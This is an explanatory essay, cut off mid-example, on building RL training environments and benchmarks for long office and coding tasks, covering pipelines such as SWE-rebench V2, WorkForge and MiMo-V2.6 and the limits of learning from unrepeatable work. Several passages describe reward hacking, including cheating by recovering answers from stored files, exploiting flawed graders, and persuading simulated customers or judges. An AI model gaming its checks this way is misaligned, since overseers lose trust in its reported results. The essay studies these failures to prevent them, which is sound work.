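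The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel doubts that these extra skills come from short practice. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on why models tend to get worse with long contexts (the context is the text a model can take into account at once). Amodei said that a model trained with a short context may perform worse when used with a long one. Patel takes this as a hint that RL on short tasks doesn't necessarily prepare a model for long ones. If so, he asks, why should practice on office tasks prepare a model to build a business? He acknowledges that he may be reading too much into the remark.

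He probably is, because a long context and a long task are different things. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, notes that the number of steps in a task, the amount of text a model can attend to and the information it keeps between sessions can vary independently. Filing 200 expense reports one after another takes many steps but little context, while answering one question about a 500-page contract takes few steps but a long context. A harness can also help a model complete a long task by regularly summarising its progress. Amodei's remark is evidence about context length, which a laboratory can increase by training on longer contexts, at a higher cost.

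The single-service experiment is better evidence for Patel's concern. After training on 1,000 examples that each involved only one application, the model was hardly better at tasks that involved several. Whatever it learned about each application did not teach it to carry information between them.

However, builders may be able to make long tasks from short ones. *h1* (2025) joins short reasoning problems together and uses RL to train models on gradually longer sequences, rewarding only the final result. The models improved at longer reasoning and at some kinds of problem they had not practised. The connected tasks in *CompoWorld* apply a similar idea to office software. In both cases the model still trained on long tasks, which software assembled from existing parts. Reasoning problems are easier to join than office work, because each has a definite answer that can feed into the next.

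### Scores on realistic work

Three benchmarks are meant to measure whether models can do work that people are paid for. According to *DAYJOB* (2026), OpenAI's GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and experts compare a model's finished work with a professional's.

Mercor's APEX-Agents benchmark puts more weight on sustained work across files and applications. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes 480 tasks written by investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers. The tasks take place in 33 simulated workplaces (*Apodex 1.1*, 2026). When Mercor launched the benchmark in January 2026, the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, passed 24.0% of the tasks on a single attempt.

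The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects, so it is the closest to paid work outside a simulation. In 2025, the best agent could automate 2.5% of the projects. Scale AI cites this figure in a talk that presents its own training environments as part of the solution.

Both scores are old for such a fast-moving field. On AutomationBench, Jiang and colleagues measured 32.3% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 51.2% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The 2.5% score shows that good results on other benchmarks in 2025 did not yet mean that agents could complete freelance projects, but it is weak evidence of what the models of late 2026 can do.

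A high score on any of these benchmarks would show that a model can do the work in it, but not whether the model learned the skill by practising on different work. Mercor sells training tasks written by the same kinds of professional who wrote APEX-Agents. It has also published the benchmark's tasks, rubrics, expected results and files, along with the software that runs them, so anyone can build new tasks in the same form. If a laboratory buys a few thousand banking tasks and its next model does well on the banking part of APEX-Agents, the score may show only that the skill carries over from one simulated bank to another.

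In *WorkGenesis* (2026), training on constructed occupational tasks raised a model's pass rate on a version of APEX-Agents from 13.4% to 25.2%. This result is useful for someone who wants help with consulting or legal work. A better test of whether broad training teaches a general skill at working would be the model's score on occupations left out of the training.

An overall benchmark score can't show whether skills learned in simulation carry over to other work. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, 40 of them in occupations that a laboratory trained its model on, and the model's score rises from 30% to 50%. The whole gain could come from those 40 tasks, or some of it could come from the other 60.

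| | Score on the 40 trained tasks | Score on the 60 untrained tasks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| After training, with no transfer | 80% | 30% | 50% |
| After training, with full transfer | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The last two models have the same overall score, but only one has improved at work it was not trained on. To tell which one, an outsider would need to know which occupations the laboratory used in training, and laboratories treat that as a trade secret.

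A laboratory could run a better test itself by training one copy of a model on simulated work from 34 of GDPval's 44 occupations and a second copy on mathematics and code, using the same computing power for each. It would then test both copies on the other 10 occupations. If the first copy did clearly better, it would have learned something from simulated work that carries over to other jobs. To test whether this extends to paid work, the laboratory could give both copies the same new freelance projects and ask clients, without telling them which copy did the work, whether they would pay for the results. The clients' judgment matters even for occupations in the training set, since METR's reviewers rejected many code changes that had passed their tests.

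## Building environments automatically

A task typically takes an engineer a week to build at Mechanize. At that rate, the nearly one million tasks in Reflection's training run would have taken about 20,000 years of work, so a developer that wants this many tasks has to automate most of the process. In the systems that several groups described in 2026, models find or write the files, set the task, write the grader, attempt the task and fix what looks wrong. People still supply some of the knowledge, and few of the groups had anyone measure how many of the finished graders were correct.

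### Mining software histories

A builder can start from work that programmers have already done. On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, a pull request is a proposed change to a repository. Many pull requests fix a reported problem and add tests for the fix. The report provides the instruction, the fix provides the solution, and the tests provide the grader. OpenSWE's coding environments also came from real repositories.

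In *SWE-rebench V2*, Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026) started with 29.5 million pull requests and kept about one in 920, which gave them 32,079 tasks in 20 programming languages.

| Stage | Pull requests left |
|---|---|
| All pull requests collected | 29,511,758 |
| Includes tests | 8,593,722 |
| Also linked to a reported problem | 805,598 |
| Comes from a suitable repository | 583,809 |
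| Program installs, and the fix makes a failing test pass | 41,349 |
| Problem description is clear enough | 32,079 |

Installation caused many of the later losses. An agent had one attempt to install each repository's program and run its tests, and it succeeded for about 20% of repositories. On 103 tasks with a known correct set-up, the best version of the agent reproduced that set-up 27% of the time on one attempt and 63% of the time within ten. More attempts would save many of the discarded tasks but would take more computing.

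Once a program was running, the pipeline ran all the program's tests before and after the original fix. It kept the task only if at least one test changed from failing to passing. Three language models then checked each problem description, and all three had to rate it adequate.

Badertdinov and colleagues used human ratings of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks to choose the judge models and their prompt. With the chosen prompt, a judge was right about 83% of the descriptions it flagged as unclear. However, the published accuracy figures imply that it flagged only about 10% of the descriptions people had marked as unclear. Three judges will catch more of these than one judge does, but many tasks with unclear descriptions probably remain.

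The researchers had seven models attempt a sample of 300 tasks and examined the failures, instead of checking every task individually. Some tests expected names that the task description didn't give, and some descriptions relied on web pages that the model might not be able to open. A model then labelled the full collection for faults like these so that users could filter it. The collection leaves out any system that needs several connected services or an outside database, because each task has to fit in one container.

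*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on models from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, describes stricter checks on similar tasks. A coding agent attempts each task four times. A second agent reads all four transcripts, works out what a correct solution requires and looks for attempts that the tests wrongly passed or failed. This automates part of the transcript reading that Mechanize's engineers do. If a task has a reference fix, the tests must also give the same results in eight runs.

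Xiaomi also had an agent search the coding environments for ways to cheat. The agent started from known tricks, such as recovering the answer from stored files, and found many others that Xiaomi's own clean-up had missed. Xiaomi repaired the environments and ran the agent again until it found no more. Confirmed cheating then stayed below 2% of attempts throughout training, though this counts only cheating that Xiaomi's grader could detect.

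### Copies of websites

Office and web tasks often have no existing test to reuse. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, Chae, Park and Ritter (2026) had GPT-5.2 rebuild 149 websites from screenshots. For each site, the model wrote the pages, a database and a small programming library for reading the database. It then tested the site in a browser and fixed the faults it found. Building a site and about 50 tasks for it took 83.5 minutes and cost $3.60 on average.

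Kourabi and Patel reported a price of about $20,000 for a copy of a website, but the cheaper copies may be much less faithful. In a human review, the search function worked 81% of the time, and the researchers acknowledge that the copies don't match the originals exactly.

The database lets a model write a grader without first knowing the answer. One task is to find the cheapest apartment listed in Columbus, Ohio. The model that writes the task also writes a short program that does the same search through the library. If the program runs, its result becomes the expected answer, and if it fails, the task may be impossible.

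Four graduate students reviewed 30 tasks, with two students on each. They found that 90% of the tasks were possible but only 76% of the graders were correct. With so few tasks, the true share of correct graders could easily be anywhere from 60% to 90%. The most common fault was that resetting a site filled its database with different random data, so the stored answer no longer matched. Running the program again after each reset would fix this.

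Chae and colleagues then trained two small models on successful attempts from 97 of the sites. On a test of other websites, one improved from 7.9% to 13.9%, and the other gained 9.1 points. The tasks were useful for training even with many faulty graders, because a stale answer mostly causes graders to reject good work, and this kind of training uses only the attempts that pass.

### A language model as the environment

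*OCCUBENCH* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to simulate environments instead of building software. The model receives a set of rules, a list of tools, a starting state and an explanation of how the state should change. When the agent being tested calls a tool, the model writes the reply that real software might give. If the agent books a hotel room, the model has to keep track of the fact that one fewer room is free, because nothing else records it.

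The benchmark has 382 tasks based on 100 kinds of work, such as triage in an emergency department and processing customs declarations. It is meant for evaluation, not training. Its main advantage is that it can cover fields whose software outsiders could not access.

Developers can also make a simulated tool fail on purpose. In a comparison of different faults, models completed an average of 67.5% of tasks when the tools worked, 62.6% when some calls returned an obvious error, and 53.4% when the tools left out data without warning. The search tool in Surge's simulated support desk posed a similar problem.

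Both the environment and the grading depend on a model's judgement, which is a weakness. There is no database to inspect, so a model checks the record of the attempt against a rubric. The simulating model may also contradict itself or misunderstand the field. GPT-5.2 was the best agent, completing 79.6% of the tasks, but among the models that Hu and colleagues compared, it produced the worst simulations.

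With a sufficiently capable simulator, comparisons between pairs of agents agreed 85.7% of the time. That may be good enough for ranking models, because errors on single tasks can average out. Training requires a more accurate simulator, since a model could learn to exploit any mistake the simulator makes regularly.

### WorkForge, from an expert's workflow to a grader

*Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-Horizon Work Agents* (2026), by researchers at Tencent and Fudan University, describes *WorkForge*, a system that builds environments in four steps by combining human expertise with real files. *WorkForge* produced 16,665 environments in 40 fields.

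1. An expert describes a workflow. The description covers the materials needed, the decisions involved and the finished product. A teacher might describe how to mark a test, group the mistakes and write an explanation for each group.
2. An agent searches the web for real files that fit the workflow and puts them in a folder, keeping their original organisation. It then records what each file is for and lists facts about the contents that a program or a judge can check.
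3. A model writes the instruction, a hidden solution plan and the grader from these facts. It checks the plan's main claims against the files. Programs grade fixed properties, such as a value in a report, and a model judge grades the rest.
4. Another agent attempts the task without seeing the plan or the grader. The system scores and stores its attempt for use in training.

One published example starts from a public collection of stock market data with 297 files in 16 folders. The model must act as an investment strategist, compare several investment styles across regions and recommend where to invest. It must deliver a presentation, a spreadsheet and a cleaned data file.

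The files are easy to misread because some list monthly and annual returns one after the other, and some use −99.99 for missing values. The solution plan initially had all the international data starting in July 1990. When the system checked the files, it found that one emerging-markets set began a year earlier, and it corrected the date before using it in the grader. The finished grader has 8 items checked by programs and 15 by a model judge.

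The same example shows that a correct fact may not be the most important one. The agent that attempted the task noticed that some emerging-market figures were missing until July 1992, so a fair comparison of all the styles had to start then. The published grader item about the 1989 start date would not catch an analysis that began too early. Another item requires a common period for all regions, but the judge would have to recognise which period was fair.

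### What the WorkForge results show

The researchers trained two models on attempts by a stronger model, GLM 5.3, using supervised training and no RL.

| Model | GDPval before → after | APEX-Agents before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base | 45.5 → 73.6 | 5.0 → 21.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 79.4 → 82.4 | 25.7 → 29.9 |

These are rubric scores with partial credit, and the GDPval figures cover 201 text-only tasks. The first model gained 28.1 points on GDPval and 16.3 on APEX-Agents, but it had not yet had the usual training to follow instructions and use tools. The second model had already had that training, and it gained only 3.0 and 4.2 points. Much of the first model's gains may therefore come from learning the basics of working as an agent, which it might also have learned from other successful attempts. The researchers did not test this by training the same model on an equal amount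 of other data.

They did test parts of the system separately. In one experiment, they used different graders to choose 1,000 attempts for training and then compared the resulting models.

| How the attempts were chosen | Agents' Last Exam | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Score from the model judge | 15.6 | 11.2 |
| Score from the programs | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| Average of the two scores | 22.1 | 15.4 |

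A likely explanation is that a judge can approve a polished report with wrong figures, and a program can approve a poor report because its figures are correct. The experiment supports using both kinds of grader but doesn't show how often either was wrong.

More data also helped. The score on Agents' Last Exam rose from 15.7 with 1,000 attempts to 28.7 with all of them. When the number of attempts was fixed at 1,000, attempts of 41 to 60 turns gave a score of 17.5, compared with 13.3 for attempts of up to 20 turns. Longer attempts contain more text to learn from, so the number of turns itself may not be the cause.

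The value of real files is less certain. The real folders contained 5.4 times as many files and 2.4 times as many file types as the ones a model invented for the same workflows, but the researchers did not train a model on the invented versions. In the *LegoEnv* experiments, which compared training on real and invented data, real data gave only a small advantage.

The researchers acknowledge that WorkForge needs expert workflows and files that it can legally and practically obtain, which makes confidential work hard to cover. Its graders depend on an accurate reading of the files, have had "limited expert calibration" and assess the final product rather than how the model produced it. The graders have also been tested under easier conditions than RL, where a model has many chances to find and exploit their mistakes.

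### WorkGenesis and Xiaomi's office tasks

*WorkGenesis* replaces the experts' workflows with O*NET, a public database that describes the duties of American occupations. For each of 65 occupations, the model GLM-5.2 searches for a real document to build on. It then writes any missing files, a manager's request, and a rubric averaging 42 items.

GLM-5.2 also attempts the task. Whenever the attempt loses marks on a rubric item, the system checks whether the fault lies in the attempt, the rubric or the task. It fixes faults in the rubric and the task, then checks again. If an item is still faulty after three rounds, the system discards the task and starts a new one.

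At first, the system attributed an average of 1.66 lost items per task (items on which the attempt lost marks) to the rubric and 0.92 to the task itself. Both figures fell to zero after three rounds. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the system accepts a task only when it no longer detects any such faults. It also examines only the lost items, so it misses faults that lead the rubric to give full marks for something wrong.

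*MiMo-V2.6* describes how Xiaomi generates most of the office setting. One agent plans a scenario, and others write the files and fill the databases. The tools are simple local copies of real software. A reviewing agent checks that names, dates and totals agree across the files.

An agent then explores this simulated workplace and writes tasks for it, starting from a survey of common professional tasks. Xiaomi collects attempts from models of different abilities, and a reviewer uses them to find grading criteria that are too strict or too lenient. Xiaomi also tests the grader with work that looks right but leaves the task undone, and checks that an attempt hasn't changed unrelated files.

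Unlike WorkForge and WorkGenesis, Xiaomi used its tasks for RL. Its larger model's scores on AutomationBench, coding and visual design rose during training. This shows that training on a mixture containing many automatically built tasks can work, but it doesn't isolate their contribution, because the mixture also included coding requests from Xiaomi's employees and tasks from commercial suppliers. General office and tool-use tasks made up only 12% of the mixture.

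### What is discarded and who checks the rest

| Project | Candidates discarded | Checks on the remaining tasks | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-rebench V2 | 94% of those from suitable repositories | Tests and three model judges | Problem reports, fixes, tests, and ratings for choosing the judges |
| Recreated websites | No figure | Programs, and students who reviewed 30 tasks | The original websites |
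| OccuBench | No figure; removed tasks that agents always or never solved | A model judge, using a majority of several votes | The choice of jobs |
| WorkForge | No figure | Programs and models, with little expert review | Workflows and public files |
| WorkGenesis | No figure; removed tasks still faulty after three rounds | GLM-5.2, with an unstated amount of manual inspection | Occupational descriptions and public files |
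| MiMo-V2.6 office tasks | No figure | Reviewing agents and several judges | Real files and knowledge of common tasks |

Only SWE-rebench V2 gives a full count of the candidates it discarded. The missing figures matter for estimating cost and for knowing what the training set covers. A pipeline that keeps only what it can install, simulate and check will include too few tasks that are hard to install, simulate or check. Companies that make tasks by hand would say these are the tasks most worth paying for.

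Automation has removed a lot of labour, because models can write a shop's database or a folder of invoices far faster than people can. But it is still difficult to decide whether a task is useful and its grader fair, which was already the slow part of making tasks by hand.

The results also provide little evidence about whether these systems can find the weaknesses of the strongest models, which can't learn from a stronger model's attempts. WorkGenesis trained a small model on attempts by GLM-5.2, and the small model scored below GLM-5.2 on every benchmark. On APEX-Agents, for example, it passed 25.2% of the tasks and GLM-5.2 passed 29.7%.

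### The same mistake in the task and the grader

When one model writes the task, the solution and the grader, it can make the same mistake in all three. Suppose a model builds the expense-report task from a folder of real receipts and doesn't notice that two of them are for the same taxi ride. It calculates a total of $605.00 and writes a test that requires that amount. When the same model attempts the task, it probably misses the duplicate again and passes. If it reviews the task, it finds that everything agrees. A better model that files the correct $566.50 would fail, and RL would push it towards claiming the taxi twice.

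The number of faulty tasks that survive a review depends on whether the reviewer tends to repeat the author's mistakes:

faulty tasks left = number of tasks × share with a mistake × chance that the reviewer misses it

Suppose a model makes such a mistake in 5% of 20,000 tasks, or 1,000 tasks. A reviewer that misses 10% of the mistakes would leave 100 faulty tasks. If the reviewer is the same model and repeats its mistake 80% of the time, 800 would remain. These rates are invented, but they illustrate why the choice of reviewer matters.

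WorkGenesis is the most exposed to this problem because GLM-5.2 does every part of the work. Xiaomi reduces the risk by comparing several judges and using attempts by different models. During RL, however, an earlier version of the model being trained grades Xiaomi's office tasks, and it may share that model's blind spots. Different models can also share weaknesses, as Scale's two rubric judges did.

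Builders have a good reply to this worry. Checking a solution against known facts can be much easier than finding the solution. In the stock market example, the model attempting the task had to explore hundreds of files and work out which details mattered. To check when two datasets began, the system only had to open two files and read their first lines, and this check corrected a mistake. A builder that fills a database itself has an even bigger advantage, because it can plant a duplicate receipt and record which one it is.

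The facts are most trustworthy when they come from running software rather than from a model's reading of a document. For its cybersecurity tasks, Xiaomi uses reports generated automatically when a known fault crashes a program. Both the instruction and the grader use the fault type and location from that report, and a program checks whether the model triggered the same crash. Xiaomi says the descriptions a language model wrote for an existing benchmark of this kind were often too broad or wrong.

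Checking against known facts can confirm that a figure in an investment report is right, but not that the recommendation is sensible or that the report used the most important figures. A check against a database can also fail if the data changes, as the recreated websites show. Automation therefore works best where a trustworthy record already exists, such as a programmer's tests or a crash report. For other tasks, someone still has to decide what counts as good work.

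### How capable a builder has to be

In September 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guessed that AI systems would be able to build high-quality environments mostly by themselves, with people only making suggestions, in "maybe like 3 years", or around September 2028. He thought that a new kind of environment took human engineers a few days, so a model would need to complete 24-hour tasks at least 80% of the time. He said he was unsure of these figures, and he expected AI to speed up the work substantially before then.

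Measurements since then suggest that models could reach this level earlier. METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated that it could complete half of all tasks lasting at least 16 hours, the limit of what METR's tasks can reliably measure. The length of task that a model completes 80% of the time is shorter, but the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in May that it was doubling every 4.2 months. September 2028 was 30 months after METR's test, so the length needed at the start to stay on Greenblatt's schedule is:

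24 hours / 2^(30 / 4.2) = about 10 minutes

A model that completes half of 16-hour tasks can almost certainly complete 80% of 10-minute ones. Even with a doubling time of seven months, close to METR's long-run estimate, a starting length of about 75 minutes would have been enough. If either trend continues, models will probably pass Greenblatt's threshold before September 2028.

Doing well on METR's tasks may not be enough to show that a model can build environments, because those tasks are self-contained and have clear measures of success. Making a fair grader requires noticing what an instruction leaves out, and a model could be good at long programming tasks but still poor at this.

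However, a model with far less than 80% reliability can still build useful environments if a program can detect and discard its failures. The agent in SWE-rebench V2 failed to install most repositories, but those failures never became training tasks. Xiaomi divides the work among many agents, so no single agent has to complete a three-day project alone.

Without such a check, even 80% reliability would leave one environment in five faulty. The students who reviewed the recreated websites found that about one grader in four gave the wrong result, on tasks far simpler than a few days of engineering work.

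## Work that cannot be replayed in a simulation

Much valuable work depends on how other people react, and those reactions can't be replayed. For example, a model can rebuild a shop's website for a few dollars, but it can't reproduce how the shop's customers would react. Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that laboratories can't train models directly on such work, however many environments they buy.

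### Checkable but not repeatable

RL has worked well in mathematics and coding partly because a program can check the result. Patel thinks a second condition, which he calls grindability, matters just as much. The laboratory must be able to run many parallel attempts from the same starting state, in a simulator that always responds to the same action in the same way.

| Work | Clear outcome | Same start for every attempt | Wait for the outcome |
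|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing a bug in a repository | Yes | Yes | Minutes or hours |
| Ordering from a live online shop | Yes | No, because the shop changes and blocks bots | Minutes |
| Winning a court case | Yes | No | Months or years |
| Building a business | Partly | No | Years |

The invoicing repository meets both conditions, since 64 containers can hold 64 identical copies of it. A court case produces a clear verdict, but it goes to trial only once, so nobody can test whether a different opening statement would have worked. Greenblatt of Redwood Research assumes 100 to 1,000 attempts per task. A laboratory can make that many attempts when it can copy the task, but it can't repeatedly found the same company from the same starting point.

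Identical starts matter because GRPO compares each attempt with others at the same task. When 2 of 64 copies pass, the starting state can't explain why those 2 passed and the rest failed. A law firm that wins 34 of 64 different cases doesn't know how much its arguments helped and how much it benefited from strong evidence or a sympathetic judge. Suppose a new way of arguing raises the chance of winning from 50% to 55%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, the firm would need about 1,600 comparable cases argued the old way and 1,600 argued the new way. A laboratory could run 3,200 coding attempts of 12 minutes each in an hour on 640 machines.

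Researchers call settings like these reset-free, because the learner can't return to the start, and non-stationary, because the world keeps changing. Patel acknowledges that they are a known open problem in RL. They are a problem because models learn little from each training attempt, whereas a lawyer can learn a lot from one lost case.

His argument applies to outcomes that depend on other people, not to whole professions. Lawyers also search documents and draft briefs, which a model can practise any number of times. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes a legal benchmark in which a model must find the relevant facts across several documents, and a submission with an invented citation scores zero. OpenAI claims GPT-6.2 Astra passes at more than twice the rate of Claude Fable 5.2. Practice on such tasks could make a model very useful to a law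 firm without teaching it what persuades a jury.

### Progress in computer use

Patel's main example is computer use, in which a model works through a screen, mouse and keyboard. A program can easily check whether an order went through, yet he thought models were improving much more slowly at computer use than at coding. He argued that this was because a laboratory can't send a thousand agents through the same Amazon checkout, since Amazon would detect and block them. Laboratories can use copies of websites, but he considered these too laborious to build by hand. He expected rapid progress once models could build faithful copies themselves.

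Short computer tasks are no longer very difficult for the best AI systems. The top system passed 90.2% of the tasks in the OSWorld-Verified benchmark, which take a person a couple of minutes each, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026).

The 108 workflows in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. One is a harder version of Priya's expense report. The model must follow a PDF tutorial, find the right amount among untidy receipts, trace the order through email and bank records, react to a message that arrives halfway through, and ask the user about an inconsistency.

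The benchmark has two scores that are easy to confuse. Full completion is the share of tasks in which every checkpoint passes (there are about 27 per task), and the partial score is the average share of checkpoints passed. According to Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026), the official leaderboard had not changed between 25 June and September, so most later results come from the companies themselves. Steel.dev, which tracks published scores, lists all of these results except Qwen-CUA-Max's, which come from its developers' report *Qwen-CUA* (2026).

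| Model | Who ran the test | Full completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | The benchmark's authors | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Qwen-CUA-Max | Its developers | 21.2% | 53.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI | 27.3% | 62.7% |
| Sai | Simular, its developer | 28.3% | 73.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI | 31.4% | 68.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 32.0% | 66.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading | 41.7% | 77.9% |
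| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, on a subset that needs no internet access | not given | 72.6% |

Sai completed 28% of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks, but Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark*, took its partial score to mean that it could handle about three-quarters of them without human help.

The rows are not strictly comparable. Anthropic's own table, which Vellum reproduces, gives Claude Opus 5 a full-completion score of 39.6%, eight points more than Snorkel AI measured, so differences in the test could explain much of Fable 5.1's lead. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a newer model on 9 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days later, but Steel.dev's list from late November includes neither.

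Even with these reservations, full completion rose from about 21% in June to between 31% and 42% within a few months, which does not seem slow. Companies also sell the skill for routine work. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), OpenAI gives entering invoices into an accounting program as its example of a high-volume job for GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model that operates desktop software.

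This progress fits Patel's prediction, since models now build cheap copies of websites, but it doesn't prove that replayability was the main obstacle. He also mentions that early training includes little high-quality visual material and that video quickly fills a model's context, and either of these problems could have eased too.

Agents still fail when tasks can be replayed, which suggests a different obstacle. *OSWorld 2.0* runs its own copies of 31 web services, partly to avoid the bot blocks Patel describes, so every attempt can start from the same state. The models could click and type well enough, but they forgot constraints, missed new messages, guessed when they should have asked, and spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and fixing their own errors. On the longest workflows, the best agents almost never finished the whole job, as Snorkel AI also reports.

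### How little a long attempt teaches

Long tasks are hard to learn from even when a laboratory can replay them perfectly. If a grader gives only a pass or a fail, and the model passes with probability p, the average information in one result is at most the binary entropy of the pass rate:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The unit is the bit, the information in the result of a fair coin toss. At a pass rate of 2%, the formula gives about 0.14 bits, because passes are informative but rare, and the laboratory expected nearly all the failures.

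| Pass rate | Most information per attempt | From 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.011 bits | 0.7 bits |
| 2% | 0.14 bits | 9 bits |
| 10% | 0.47 bits | 30 bits |
| 50% | 1 bit | 64 bits |
| 98% | 0.14 bits | 9 bits |

The formula doesn't include the length of the rollout, so a ten-hour attempt has the same information limit as a ten-minute one. The limit on information per hour is therefore 60 times lower for the ten-hour attempt.

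In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AIGI, 2025), Toby Ord of the University of Oxford compares reinforcement learning (RL) with ordinary training on text. A model learning to predict text gets feedback on every token, worth up to 16 bits at first and about 3 bits later. In RL, it may write a million tokens on a task that would take a person an hour and a half, then receive at most one bit. Text prediction therefore provides around a million times as much information for the same computing power. If the model passed 2% of its attempts, the ratio would be about 20 million.

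Patel's version focuses on the pass rate. Suppose the answer is one token and the model gives it the right probability only 2% of the time. Showing the model the correct answer provides −log₂ 0.02, or 5.6 bits, while letting it guess and marking the guess provides 0.14 bits on average. At a pass rate of 50%, each method provides one bit. RL therefore works worst early on, when the model nearly always fails. This is another reason to give a model supervised training first and to avoid tasks it almost never passes.

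Ord's figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and it may learn less from either method. He suggests that rewarding partial success could raise the limit in RL. A grader with 27 checkpoints could in theory provide 27 bits per attempt if each checkpoint were independent and had even odds. But real checkpoints overlap, and Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a finer score.

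Good checkpoints also take a lot of human work. *OSWorld-Pro* (Yi Dong, 2026) splits more than 300 computer tasks into over 2,800 subgoals and uses more than 67,000 human annotations, or roughly 220 per task. Each checkpoint also gives models something else to exploit. *OSWorld 2.0* describes a task that requires the shortest walking route but whose grader checks only the places along it, so a driving route earns credit.

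Another reply is that a few bits of information may be enough if they are relevant. Ord observes that it is nearly always useful to know whether an attempt succeeded, unlike the exact wording of a hasty internet comment. Patel adds that RL changes a model only as much as success requires, which helps the model keep what it has already learned.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero experiment supports this reply. The model made about 5.3 million attempts, so the verdicts on its answers contained at most 5.3 million bits, or two-thirds of a megabyte. Its score on the olympiad qualifying exam still rose about fivefold. It had already learned much of its mathematics from text, so it mostly had to learn from the verdicts which of its abilities to use. A model that had to learn how juries think from verdicts alone would need far more of them.

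Ord guesses that RL can teach great depth in the chosen tasks but little breadth beyond them. The evidence on transfer is mixed and neither confirms nor rules this out. Ord later analyzed OpenAI's reasoning models in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* and estimated that RL needs 10,000 times more computing power to match the gain from letting a model reason 100 times longer. Low information per token can't explain this by itself, because a constant disadvantage multiplies the compute needed for every improvement by the same factor without making later improvements harder than earlier ones. Information per token would also have to keep falling, as it does when attempts get longer during training.

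### Simulated colleagues and customers

Builders can make some work that involves other people repeatable by having a language model play those people. In *OSWorld 2.0*, the simulated user answers questions using only a limited set of facts. The model being tested can ask the user about an inconsistency in an expense claim, for example, and every attempt gets an answer based on the same facts. During some tasks, simulated colleagues also send messages that change what the user needs.

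A simulated manager is a good way to test whether a model knows when to ask questions, but it imitates a real office less well. It replies at once and stays patient through repeated questions, while a real manager might take two days and not answer what was asked. The simulated manager also can't mention problems that the environment's builder never wrote down, though new employees learn much of their job from such remarks.

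The model playing the user may also be too similar to the one doing the work. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) used Qwen3.7-Plus as the agent, the simulated user and the judge in its tests on OSWorld 2.0. Two copies of one model are likely to read an ambiguous question in the same way, so the simulated user may understand a question that would have confused a person.

In training, the model could learn to exploit the simulated person. Suppose a laboratory trains a sales agent on simulated customers who tend to agree after the agent repeats an offer three times. RL would reward the repetition, even though real customers would hang up. Scale's weak rubric judge led to the same problem, because RL rewarded whatever the judge overrated. Similarly, a model trained to win cases before a simulated jury would learn to persuade the language model that plays the jurors.

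Builders can reduce the risk that simulated customers behave unrealistically by using several different models to play them and by comparing their behavior with that of real customers. If 8% of a shop's real customers cancel after a late delivery and only 1% of the simulated ones do, the simulated customers are too forgiving. Even if the two rates matched, that wouldn't show that the simulated customers respond realistically to an approach nobody has tried.

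### A real company's records

Scale AI sells a compromise between invented offices and live ones. Its sales page, *RL Environments*, describes an environment based on the 2023 to 2026 history of a mobile game studio with 51 employees. Scale AI anonymised the studio's records, then refilled them so that they stayed consistent with one another. The environment has ten software systems and at least 76 scenarios in areas such as finance, marketing and engineering. The longest tasks take more than 500 tool calls.

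Real records contain details a builder might not think to invent, such as an abandoned plan that three later documents still mention. These records are hard to get because companies rarely share complete workflows that involve sensitive data or private tools.

However, records show only what happened after the decisions people made. If the studio cut a game's price in March 2024, the records show the sales that followed, but not what sales would have been at the old price. A model can use them to practise explaining the sales figures, but it can't practise choosing the price unless someone also simulates the players. Trading has the same limitation, because the recorded share prices a model replays don't move when it buys.

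It is also unclear how much the real history helps training. Scale AI reports that Qwen3.8-27B gained 13 points on Toolathlon and 3 points on AutomationBench, but those gains come from its separate, reconstructed environments of an accounting firm, a mortgage broker and a logistics company.

### Learning from users

Patel proposes letting models learn from the work they do for customers. He estimates that 30–50% of a lab's computing power goes to running models for users, and almost none of that use improves the model. Users' work also shows which mistakes a model makes in real organisations.

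The coding company Cursor already does a simple version of this. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, and Cursor updates the model based on which suggestions people accept. Patel says the model handles more than 400 million requests a day. This works because the suggestions are short, users accept or reject them within seconds, and every user's response trains the same skill. A model that helps one company prepare a lawsuit has none of these advantages. Patel says no one has yet shown models learning different things for different users in this way.

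To learn from a single company, a model would have to extract much more from each session. The method Patel discusses most is on-policy self-distillation.

1. The model works with a user for a long session and picks up facts and habits from the conversation, which stay in its context.
2. A copy with the same weights but without that context attempts a task. The copy is the student, and the model with the context is the teacher.
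3. For each token that the student writes, the laboratory calculates the probability that the teacher would have given it.
4. The laboratory adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

Suppose the teacher has spent a week in an accounts department that files taxis under "Ground transport". Treating each category as one token for simplicity, the probabilities might be:

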